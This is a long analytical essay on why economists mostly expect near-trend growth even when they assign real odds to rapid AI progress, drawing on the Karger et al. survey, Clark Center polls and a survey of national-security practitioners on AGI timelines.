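# Why the view that transformative AI is near is a minority position among economists and policymakers, and how to weigh it

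## What is being forecast, and what counts as a minority view

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, who thought it possible before 2030, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who expected it by 2027 if not sooner. Korinek, an economist, wrote that the world looks increasingly likely to change in this way before his children have grown up.

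Most economists do not expect transformative AI soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and found a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth for the US economy, close to its recent pace. Policymakers are divided. Part of the disagreement is real, and part comes from people using the same words to answer different questions, so this section starts by defining the terms.

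### Four terms for advanced AI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal contrast this definition, which is based on AI's effects, with that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which describes the technology itself. AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, whether or not anyone buys it or the economy changes as a result.

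Even specialists define "transformative" AI differently. Korinek applies the term to systems that approach mastery of all cognitive work, which makes it nearly a synonym for AGI. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, count AI as transformative if it breaks either of two long-standing patterns in rich countries: steady growth in output per person, and a steady share of income going to workers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require productivity growth to rise at least three to five times. A person could accept one of these and reject another. Short timelines here means the belief that transformative AI is more likely than not within about ten years. The dispute over them makes most sense under Karnofsky's definition, because economists and policymakers care about consequences.

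AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" in several surveys, the third in autumn 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that it arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That is a much higher bar than AGI, because it covers every task, including plumbing, and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. The bar is low in another respect. The instructions add "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do the work would count even if it were still in a laboratory.

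Explosive growth is economic growth of roughly 30% a year, about ten times the modern rate. Some economists use it as the test of whether AI has been transformative, which again changes what is being forecast.

Another option is to define the threshold by the share of human tasks that machines can do. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did for work in 1800. People moved on to other tasks, which changed the set of tasks used to calculate the share.

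An economist might think AGI will probably exist by 2033, and expect that by then a computer will read scans, draft contracts and write software as well as the professionals who do so now. She might also expect that new drugs will still spend years in trials, that people will still have to lift patients out of bed, and that courts and insurers will still want a human signature. She could then consistently put AGI by 2033 at 60%, transformative AI by 2036 at 15%, high-level machine intelligence by 2036 at 5% and explosive growth by 2036 at 1%. A colleague might hold roughly the reverse view, doubting that AI will match people at most cognitive work but thinking that a system with large gaps in its abilities could still remake manufacturing and medicine. Wladawsky-Berger describes a view of that sort as gaining ground in policy circles.

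### Three claims that travel together

The economist in the example accepts the claim that AI capabilities will advance fast but doubts the claim that fast progress will change the economy much. A third claim, that governments should act now, does not follow from either of these and does not require both. Karger and colleagues complain that public discussion often merges these questions, and they designed their survey to separate them.

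AI's economic effect depends on adoption, the extent to which people and firms use it, as well as on its capabilities. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the most advanced, the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described only capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting new systems into old organisations could delay their use. The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to "moderate" or "rapid" progress, yet the same group forecast economic growth near its recent trend. Many economists therefore accept much of the claim about capabilities but not the claim about the economy.

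The case for acting now is just as separable from the other two. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a statement, "We Must Act Now", in which leading economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation for radically more powerful AI. "We Must Act Now" warns that AI *could* reshape the economy at unprecedented speed. Someone who thinks this 10% likely can honestly sign it, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. Conversely, someone may be sure that transformative AI is close and still oppose early legislation because they expect legislators to get it wrong.

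Research papers, like signatures, are a poor way to count believers. At a conference in September 2025, the organisers asked economists to suspend disbelief, assume that a very powerful AI exists, and work out what would follow in their own fields. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, justify the exercise by calling it a "non-zero probability scenario". The exercise produced sixteen papers on the economics of transformative AI. They are evidence that economists find the subject worth studying, but give almost no indication of how many expect transformative AI.

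### What the growth numbers mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces for final use in a year, and growth forecasts normally refer to inflation-adjusted GDP. GDP is an imperfect measure of how much AI changes life. Agrawal and colleagues cite Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that it misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. A forecast of ordinary GDP growth is therefore not quite a forecast that little will change.

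GDP can grow because people work more, because firms install more machines and buildings, or because both get more out of what they have. Total factor productivity (TFP) is what is left after subtracting the first two. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) equates its growth with the rise in output that comes from innovation, including technical progress. In the standard accounting,

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth).

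Suppose output grows by 2.5%, capital by 3% and labour by 0.5%, and capital earns 40% of income. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of growth and labour for 0.3, which leaves 1 point for total factor productivity (TFP). These inputs are invented, but US TFP growth is about 1% a year. TFP growth is useful here because a rush to build data centres can raise GDP by itself, whereas TFP growth more closely measures whether the economy has become better at producing things. To meet the threshold that Wladawsky-Berger reports, TFP growth would have to reach roughly 3 to 5% a year.

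For jobs, the main measure in later forecasts is the labour-force participation rate, the fraction of adults who have work or are looking for it. In the United States it was 62.6% in January 2025. The better-known unemployment rate counts people without work only if they are looking for it, so a translator who loses her clients and stops looking lowers participation but isn't counted as unemployed. About 270 million Americans are aged 16 or over and outside institutions and the armed forces, so one percentage point is about 2.7 million people. Participation also falls when a population ages, so a forecast of decline is not in itself a forecast about AI.

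Growth compounds, and intuition handles this badly. An economy that grows at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) | Years to grow twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.9 | 121 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 2.4 | 87 |
| 10% | 7 | 11 | 31 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 | 11 |

The last column uses a twentyfold rise in living standards because that is about how much they have risen in advanced economies since the Industrial Revolution, according to Korinek's article. Over roughly 250 years, that is only 1.2% a year per person, which would look slow in an annual growth forecast. People who expect transformative AI have in mind a change of that size within a few decades or less. Growth of 10% a year would achieve it in about 31 years, ignoring population growth. Most people would call that transformative, though it is only a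 third of the explosive rate. Any finance minister would be delighted with growth of 3.5%, but at that rate a twentyfold rise would take most of a century.

### Two ways to be in the minority

A view can be a minority view because few people hold it or because many people each give it a low probability. The two are easy to confuse because the average probability can be the same in both cases.

A mean forecast of 14% among a hundred economists can describe very different groups. Fourteen of them might be certain that an event will happen and the other eighty-six certain that it won't, or all hundred might give it a 14% chance. In the first case, a minority believes the event will happen, and the obvious next step is to find out what they know or what has misled them. In the second, there is no such minority. Everyone thinks the event is unlikely, but still about as likely as rolling a six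 with one die, and people take precautions against chances of that size.

Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave the rapid scenario a mean probability of 14%. This does not mean that 14% of them expect it. Half gave it 10% or less, a quarter gave it 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Given these figures and the mean, at most about one in six of the economists can have thought the scenario more likely than not, and it is possible that none did. The distribution is much closer to one in which many economists give the scenario a small probability than to one in which a few are convinced of it and the rest dismiss it. The scenario also describes a level of AI capability, so the 14% is not a probability of transformative AI.

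Asking people to predict a verdict can also cause confusion. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match to reality in 2030. The probability that the panel picks "rapid" is different from the share of panelists who will pick it, though both are expressed as percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts and skilled forecasters. It had to revise its first report because of an error involving this kind of framing, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

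### Reading the surveys

Most headline results are medians, the answer with half of the respondents above it and half below. One person who forecasts growth of 400% has little effect on a median, but medians also hide small chances of large events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 9% probability to growth of 30% a year and otherwise expects about 2%. Her mean forecast is 4.5%, but her median is about 2%, and even her 90th percentile, the value she thinks growth has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, is within the ordinary range. Karger and colleagues asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of GDP growth and took the median of each across respondents. Someone with her views could give all three percentiles without revealing that she considers explosive growth possible.

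Conditional forecasts show some of what medians leave out. An unconditional forecast accounts for all possibilities, including that AI disappoints, while a conditional one assumes that a stated scenario comes true. If a respondent expects 8% growth under rapid progress and 2% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 10% chance, her unconditional forecast is 2.6%. Someone who thinks AI is economically unimportant could give the same number. Her conditional forecast, read alongside it, shows that she thinks AI would matter a great deal if it progressed rapidly, but that it probably won't do so by the date in question.

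Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047, which does not mean that half of the researchers expected high-level machine intelligence by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

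Non-response can bias a survey if the people who reply differ from those who don't. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the AI Impacts series, received replies from 352 of 1,634 authors, or 21%. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, or 3%, completed a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger, less cited and more often European than those in the sampling frame, the list of people the researchers set out to survey. The team gave more weight to groups that were under-represented by experience and by continent, and this changed the results little. But weighting can only correct for differences that have been measured. If economists who think the subject is silly were less likely to reply than others of the same age and continent, the weighting would not correct for their absence. The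 bias could equally run the other way.

Question wording probably distorts the forecasts more than any of this. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence and others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. It is hard to see how machines could do every task but not every job, or the reverse, yet the aggregate dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116 respectively. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. Respondents may have read "automation" as requiring adoption, despite the instructions, or earlier questions about particular occupations may have reminded them how many jobs are hard to automate.

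Even with the same definition, changing the form of the question changed the answer by a factor of two. Some researchers were asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence within set numbers of years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. Others were asked how many years it would take for the probability to reach set levels, and they put the 50% point at 17 years. Both groups were drawn from the same population and answered in the same autumn. If an economist and an AI engineer answer different questions in different years and their forecasts differ by twenty years, their professions may explain very little of the gap.

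## What economists forecast and where they disagree

One way around this problem is to ask everyone the same questions over the same period. Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026 with economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the American public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Each person made an unconditional forecast for the US economy, then made further forecasts assuming AI had reached a stated level by 2030. Comparing each person's answers makes it possible to tell whether people disagree about AI or about its effect on the economy.

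### Who took part

Ninety of the 147 experts who finished the questionnaire were economists, and the team kept the 69 who met its criteria. It also kept 27 people who work at AI companies and 25 who study AI policy at American think tanks. It mostly reports these 52 together as "AI experts", although almost half of them do not build AI. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the public also finished the questionnaire.

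Of the 69 economists, 43 work on growth and technological change, 24 work on the economics of AI, and two belong to a group the team called "well-known". For that group, the team invited Nobel laureates, economists on a long-running polling panel, and authors near the top of a publication ranking, but hardly any took part. Across the sample, 58% have at least 1,000 citations and 45% have at least sixteen years of experience, so it isn't junior. But nearly all are specialists who could give a working day to the study, and weighting can't make two people representative of the profession's most famous members. The team's weighting lowered the growth forecasts somewhat and made the labour-force participation forecasts more extreme.

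Experts earned $100 an hour, and ten of them could win $500 for the quality of their written reasons. No one earned more for an accurate forecast, and such a reward would have been hard to arrange for a question about 2050.

### Three versions of 2030

In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, completes half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and tops up an online grocery order. Some homes have a robot that can unload the dishwasher.

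In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.

In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in months or even days. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal, clerk and customer service agent, and could write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate its contract. Robots can help in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues add in their summary of the survey that AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

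An ability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. That condition removes the common objection that capable AI might not matter because it would cost too much or fail too often.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45%, and the public gave the rapid one 18.1%. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, compared with 61% for economists. On this evidence, people who work on AI or AI policy do not expect much more AI progress by 2030 than economists do, so ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for the economists' later growth forecasts.

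### The growth forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in US GDP, averaged over five years.

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
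| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth over the five years to 2025 averaged 2.4%, so the economists' 2.5% is barely a change, although it is higher than most official projections. It looks odd beside their 61% for moderate or rapid progress. Their conditional forecasts clear this up. For 2025–2029, the median economist expects growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

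0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%.

Averaging medians is only a rough check, but it shows that the economists are not contradicting themselves. They assign most of the probability of significant progress to the moderate scenario, which they think would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth compared with slow progress. In their written reasons, they most often cited slow adoption, but also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

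Karger and colleagues calculate that the rapid scenario, in which machines outdo people at most tasks, would leave the US economy at $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion that the unconditional forecasts imply. Even so, the median economist expects slower output growth in this scenario than the average of 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973. The median forecast for TFP growth in the same scenario is 2.5% a year by 2045–2049, about two and a half times the present rate but short of the three- to fivefold rise that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal reportedly require before they call AI transformative.

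Economists were much less certain about this scenario than about the future in general. The typical economist gave an 80% chance that annual growth in 2045–2049 would fall between 1% and 7%. At the low end of that range, the economy would grow more slowly than it does today, even with AI that surpasses people at most tasks.

The AI experts' 5.3% is the highest figure in the table, and at that rate the economy would double in about 13 years instead of 20. No group's median is near 30%, so explosive growth is a minority forecast in every group. A quarter of the AI experts forecast 10% or more and the rest forecast 10% or less, so explosive growth can be the central forecast of at most a quarter of them, even assuming the rapid scenario.

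This may surprise anyone who follows the public debate. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects predictions from AI insiders. Dario Amodei predicts growth of 10 to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner claims it could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people, apparently more than once, to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s. Karger's team sampled industry respondents at random from research and engineering staff, who may be less bullish than colleagues who write essays about the future. The most bullish people may also have been unwilling to spend eight hours taking part, and the team concedes that it may have missed those with the most extreme expectations.

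### Jobs, adoption and policy

Economists expect labour-force participation to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050. These are unconditional forecasts, so they include the effects economists expect AI to have. In the rapid scenario, they expect 55% in 2050. To estimate how much of the fall in that scenario AI would cause, Karger and colleagues subtracted the 55% from the slow-scenario forecast of 59.2%. The difference of 4.2 points comes to about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million. The estimate assumes that AI eliminates no jobs in the slow scenario, and that the two scenarios differ in nothing else that affects work.

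The low end of the economists' forecasts for labour force participation is more alarming than the median. Pooling their full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress gives about a 14% chance that the participation rate will be below 45%. At today's population, a rate that low would mean more than 40 million fewer people in the labour force. The median forecast for unemployment in the same scenario is only 6%, but the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work.

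Forecasts of slow adoption help explain why economists don't expect faster growth. Generative AI assisted an estimated 3.35% of American working hours in 2024. The median economist expects 10.1% in 2030, or 24.2% in the rapid scenario, in which AI could do most cognitive work as cheaply as people can. In that scenario, economists expect the share to reach 62% by 2050, yet their growth forecast rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. Slow adoption can explain a low forecast for the 2020s, but it can't fully explain one for the 2040s, when most work would involve AI. Economists must also think that widely used AI adds only modestly to growth, or that something else will cancel the gain.

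More surprisingly, the median economist expects white-collar workers to keep roughly their current 20.4% share of the labour force even in the rapid scenario, in which AI beats every paralegal and clerk. The median forecast is 20 to 21% in both 2030 and 2050, while AI experts expect 18% in 2050 and superforecasters 16%. Economists also ranked occupations by expected job growth to 2030, with care workers, health professionals and the armed forces near the top and keyboard clerks near the bottom. The order changed little when they assumed rapid AI progress, and it had no visible relation to a standard measure of each occupation's exposure to AI.

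Economists and the public disagree far more about policy than about growth. Nearly 72% of economists and most of the public support retraining for displaced workers, worth up to $25,000 a year for two years. But 57.1% of the public supports a federal job guarantee, compared with only 13.7% of economists, even though economists thought it would raise participation more than any other policy on the list. For a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, support is 47.9% among the public and 37.4% among economists. The two groups forecast nearly the same growth and similar participation, so their forecasts cannot explain the gap in policy views.

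### The Clark Center polls

Most well-known economists did not complete the eight-hour questionnaire, apparently because of its length, but many of them answer much shorter ones. The Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago, regularly polls more than 80 economists in the United States and Europe. Karger's team looked for well-known economists on its American panel, among other places. In the Center's 2025 poll, *AI and Growth*, panellists said whether they agreed that AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. The Center gives more weight to answers from people who say they are confident.

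| Answer | US panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

Very few of these economists said that AI would not raise growth substantially, so flat scepticism is also a minority view among them. One who did was Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate whose estimate of AI's effect is among the lowest in the literature. He wrote that the applications needed for large gains do not exist yet, and that complex organisations will take time to adopt them once they do.

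The 46% of US economists who agreed do not necessarily expect transformative AI. The guide to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines "substantial" as large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, so someone who expects US growth to rise from 2% to 2.5% could agree, as could someone who expects it to reach 30%. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, agreed and explained that he thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least 0.5 of a percentage point to productivity growth. His figure is close to the median forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, in which TFP growth rises from about 1% now to 1.5% by 2045–2049. The well-known economists missing from that survey therefore do not seem to hold radically different views, though a poll with four possible answers can't rule it out.

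Surveys from 2026 show economists paying more attention to AI without revising their growth forecasts much. The National Association for Business Economics (NABE 2026) surveyed 152 of its members in late January and early February and reported that AI had joined the deficit, housing and immigration among their main structural policy concerns, though this doesn't show what effects they forecast. That spring, Semafor's report on the Karger survey cited a *New York Times* observation that economists have mostly doubted AI's effect on employment but are starting to take seriously the possibility that it could soon disrupt the labour market.

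### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), written before the survey came out, the economist Tom Cunningham listed fourteen published estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI's abilities will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt a given system or how well its services can replace those of people.

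The list supports his argument. Acemoglu gets 0.07 by assuming that AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get 18% by assuming that machines can do everything within twenty. One calculation concerns a useful office tool and the other a replacement for human labour, so it is unsurprising that the answers differ. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* starts with the same pair of economists, and the first of its three explanations for the gap is also a disagreement over which jobs AI can automate.

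But published estimates don't reliably show what people believe. The 30-point entry comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, and Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said that he does not personally expect such growth in the United States within ten years. Korinek and Suh were also working out what would follow from a scenario. They and Acemoglu could accept each other's calculations, because the two rest on different assumptions about AI. Other economists in the list disagree even though they have broadly similar AI in mind. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 of a point a year, almost ten times his figure.

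Karger's survey allows a better test, because each respondent gave both the odds of rapid progress and its effect.

### Two forecasters

Suppose Ada and Ben both think that growth will be 10% a year if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it doesn't. Ada gives rapid progress a 50% chance and Ben gives it 5%, so Ada's unconditional forecast is 6% and Ben's is 2.4%. They disagree only about how likely rapid progress is, and if they both learned that it had arrived, they would both forecast 10%.

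Now suppose instead that Ada and Ben both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but disagree about its economic effects. Ada thinks rapid progress would bring 12% growth. Ben, who has spent his career studying hospitals, thinks it would bring 3%. Their unconditional forecasts are 4% and 2.2%. The same announcement would now widen the gap between their forecasts from 1.8 points to 9.

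Cunningham claims that real forecasters resemble Ada and Ben in the first case, but Karger and colleagues found that economists are more like Ada and Ben in the second.

### The variance decomposition

Karger and colleagues divided up the total variance in economists' forecasts, including each person's own uncertainty. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean.

They began by fitting two bell curves to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, one for growth overall and one for growth in the rapid scenario. From these curves and the probability the economist gave the rapid scenario, they worked out what growth that economist must expect if rapid progress does not happen, treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one. They then imagined drawing a scenario at random, using the economists' probabilities, then an economist, and then a growth rate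 from that economist's curve for the scenario. Each draw adds variation to the results, and the law of total variance, a standard identity in statistics, splits the total into four parts.

| Source of variation in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
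| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty about how fast the economy will grow, which would exist even without AI. Nearly all the disagreement between economists is about growth within a given scenario. For 2025–2029, this accounts for 16.1% of the variation, while disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for 0.3%. The same pattern appears in forecasts of labor force participation, household income, unemployment and wealth inequality, and in every other group surveyed. Economists who gave the rapid scenario above-average odds forecast slightly higher growth than the rest, but the two sets of forecasts overlap heavily.

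### How well the result stands up

The fifty-to-one ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because much of it follows from economists' view that the scenarios differ by only about one percentage point of growth.

In the decomposition, the contribution of disagreement about the odds is

(variance of the probabilities given to the rapid scenario) × (growth gap between scenarios)².

The published figures imply that growth would be about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than otherwise. In the first case, Ada and Ben put the odds of rapid progress at 50% and 5%. If both now expect 3% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, their unconditional forecasts are 2.5% and 2.05%. Their growth forecasts differ by less than half a point, even though they disagree widely about AI.

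With a gap that small, disagreement about the odds could not have mattered much. Economists with the same 14% average would be most divided if 14% of them were certain of the rapid scenario and the rest were certain that it won't happen. If nothing else changed, disagreement about the odds would then account for only 5.1% of the variance, less than a third of the share for disagreement about growth within scenarios. With the actual spread of probabilities, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally important only if economists thought that rapid progress adds about seven points to growth, taking it from 2% to 9%, for example.

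The small gap is itself a belief about economics, so this does not make the result an artefact, but it does limit what we can conclude. Among people who all think rapid AI would bring growth of 20 or 30%, most of the disagreement would be about the odds of rapid AI, and Cunningham would be right about them. He compared published estimates whose extremes assume very different machines, while Karger and colleagues compared economists who were given the same three descriptions. The most important disagreement between the median economist and someone like Aschenbrenner is probably over the size of the gap.

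The dates also weaken the test. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecasts in the first column cover 2025 to 2029, and one of those years was over or nearly over when people replied. Someone who expected an economic upheaval in the 2030s might sensibly have forecast little of it by 2029. The forecasts for 2045–2049 avoid this problem but have another. An economist may think that AI which fails to reach the rapid scenario by 2030 will get there by 2036, in which case the scenario hardly matters for growth in the 2040s. Two economists can also agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about AI in 2045. The decomposition counts this as disagreement about effects, although it concerns capabilities, so Cunningham could fairly count some of that 19.4% as support for his position.

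Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about its effects. If one economist is sure of slow progress and another is sure of moderate progress, both reject the rapid scenario, so their difference is counted under effects. This cannot explain much of the result. If everyone shared the median economist's view that growth differs by 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios, such disagreement could account for at most about a quarter of the 16.1%.

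Karger and colleagues also note that each scenario bundles progress in research, writing and programming with progress in robotics, so two respondents may have imagined different technologies for the same scenario. The team thinks the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. If so, these departures probably explain little of the disagreement between respondents. They could still have affected the 3.5% growth forecast, because a respondent who left out the capable robots was forecasting growth for a less powerful technology than the one described.

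The questionnaire also showed charts of past growth beside the forecast boxes, and the team acknowledges that these may have pulled people towards historical values. A forecast of 15% looks implausible beside decades of growth at around 2 or 3%. If the charts did have this effect, they would have narrowed the gap between scenarios, which is squared in the formula. Excluding some answers may have worked in the same direction. Depending on the question, the team had to drop between 11% and 21% of economists' answers from the decomposition because the forecasts within each answer were inconsistent. This can happen when someone gives the rapid scenario a high probability and a very different outcome, but gives an unconditional range too narrow to be consistent with both. The exclusions may therefore have removed some of the people for whom the scenarios mattered most.

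The economists' forecast that white-collar work would keep its share of the labour force suggests that some did not take the rapid scenario literally, though others may have reasoned that law, custom or new kinds of office work would keep people in those jobs. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits that he had failed to take the idea literally himself. After two years of working on the economics of AI, he felt he had never really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that it might happen and that, if it did, "things would go bananas". Survey respondents had much less time, with three scenarios and a dozen other questions to answer, so they may not have thought it through. But his experience is weak evidence about other economists, many of whom have thought hard about full automation and still expect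 bottlenecks to hold growth down.

LEAP put a shorter version of the questionnaire to its own respondents in February 2026, which provides a partial check. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, double the 10% in the main survey, and still forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029. The two samples differ, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind. But it is consistent with the one-point gap, because if the rapid scenario adds one point to growth, making it 10 percentage points more likely raises expected growth by only a tenth of a point. Evidence of faster AI progress will therefore barely change economists' growth forecasts unless it also changes what they think such AI would do to growth.

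## What policymakers say they expect and what governments plan for

Policymakers are harder to survey than economists. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute as saying that her colleagues had found people in American national security very difficult to reach. The evidence on what policymakers expect comes from a few surveys, their public statements, and government plans and budgets.

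What policymakers privately expect, what they say in public and what they plan for can differ without anyone being dishonest. A senator might tell a pollster in confidence that AGI will arrive by 2032, avoid the subject in speeches because her voters care more about electricity bills, and vote on a budget based on 1.8% annual growth.

### A survey of national security practitioners

The best evidence that some policymakers expect AGI soon is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people surveyed between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Some 87% work or have worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, and this group includes former under secretaries and retired generals. The rest are mostly academics, researchers and technologists who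 work closely with the defence establishment.

The team asked when "AGI-like" systems would emerge, meaning future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". Matching people in all domains is a higher bar than matching them at most cognitive work, but the definition doesn't require AI to be as cheap or reliable as a person, or to be in use. The team also asked about "ASI-like" systems (artificial superintelligence), which would significantly surpass people in all domains.

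Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI-like systems. The median 50% date, which the team calls the best guess, was 2032. Some 63% of respondents named 2032 or earlier, and 80% named 2035 or earlier. According to the web page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median 90% date was 2040, so the typical respondent saw a 10% chance that such systems would not arrive by then. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty people thought AI would never reach it.

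A majority of this sample, about four in five people, believe that AGI is more likely than not within ten years. This is a stronger result than the economists' average of 14% for the rapid scenario, because it is the share of people who hold the belief themselves.

This is still a belief about capabilities. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions, on subjects from nuclear command to cyber defence, but the published findings include no forecast of growth or employment. The closest is an open question about what AI offers humanity, which over a quarter of respondents answered with economic abundance or relief from labour. Those answers show what they hope for, and perhaps what they think possible, but not what they expect by 2036.

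Many of the respondents' comments on the armed forces resemble the economists' reasons for expecting slow adoption. Roughly a quarter of the answers about what will hold back military use of AI mentioned slow and outdated procurement. Others complained of data that different systems can't share, officials with almost no tolerance for failed programmes, and leaders who underestimate how hard it is to fit AI into military equipment. Someone who has seen these obstacles might well expect AGI in 2032 and still forecast growth of 2.5%.

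### How far the result can be generalised

The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and followed up participants' suggestions of others to ask. Of those invited, 111 (32%) finished the survey, compared with 3% in the survey of economists. The higher response rate doesn't make the sample representative, because the institute recruited through its own contacts, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say they did not aim for a representative sample. They warn that it probably has too many people who consider AI an important policy issue.

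The sample almost certainly overrepresents people with an interest in AI. Some 93% of respondents have worked on AI policy, risk or strategy at some level, and 85% deal with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs, which is probably a far higher share than in the State Department, for example. Respondents received $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. That sum is unlikely to have motivated many senior people, such as retired generals, so interest in the subject was probably the main reason for taking part.

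The respondents' comments suggest that a random sample of the national security sector would have given later dates for AGI. Almost all of them agreed that the sector underestimates the pace of AI progress, and one wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI". They may be wrong about their colleagues, since people who specialise in a subject often think that everyone else neglects it.

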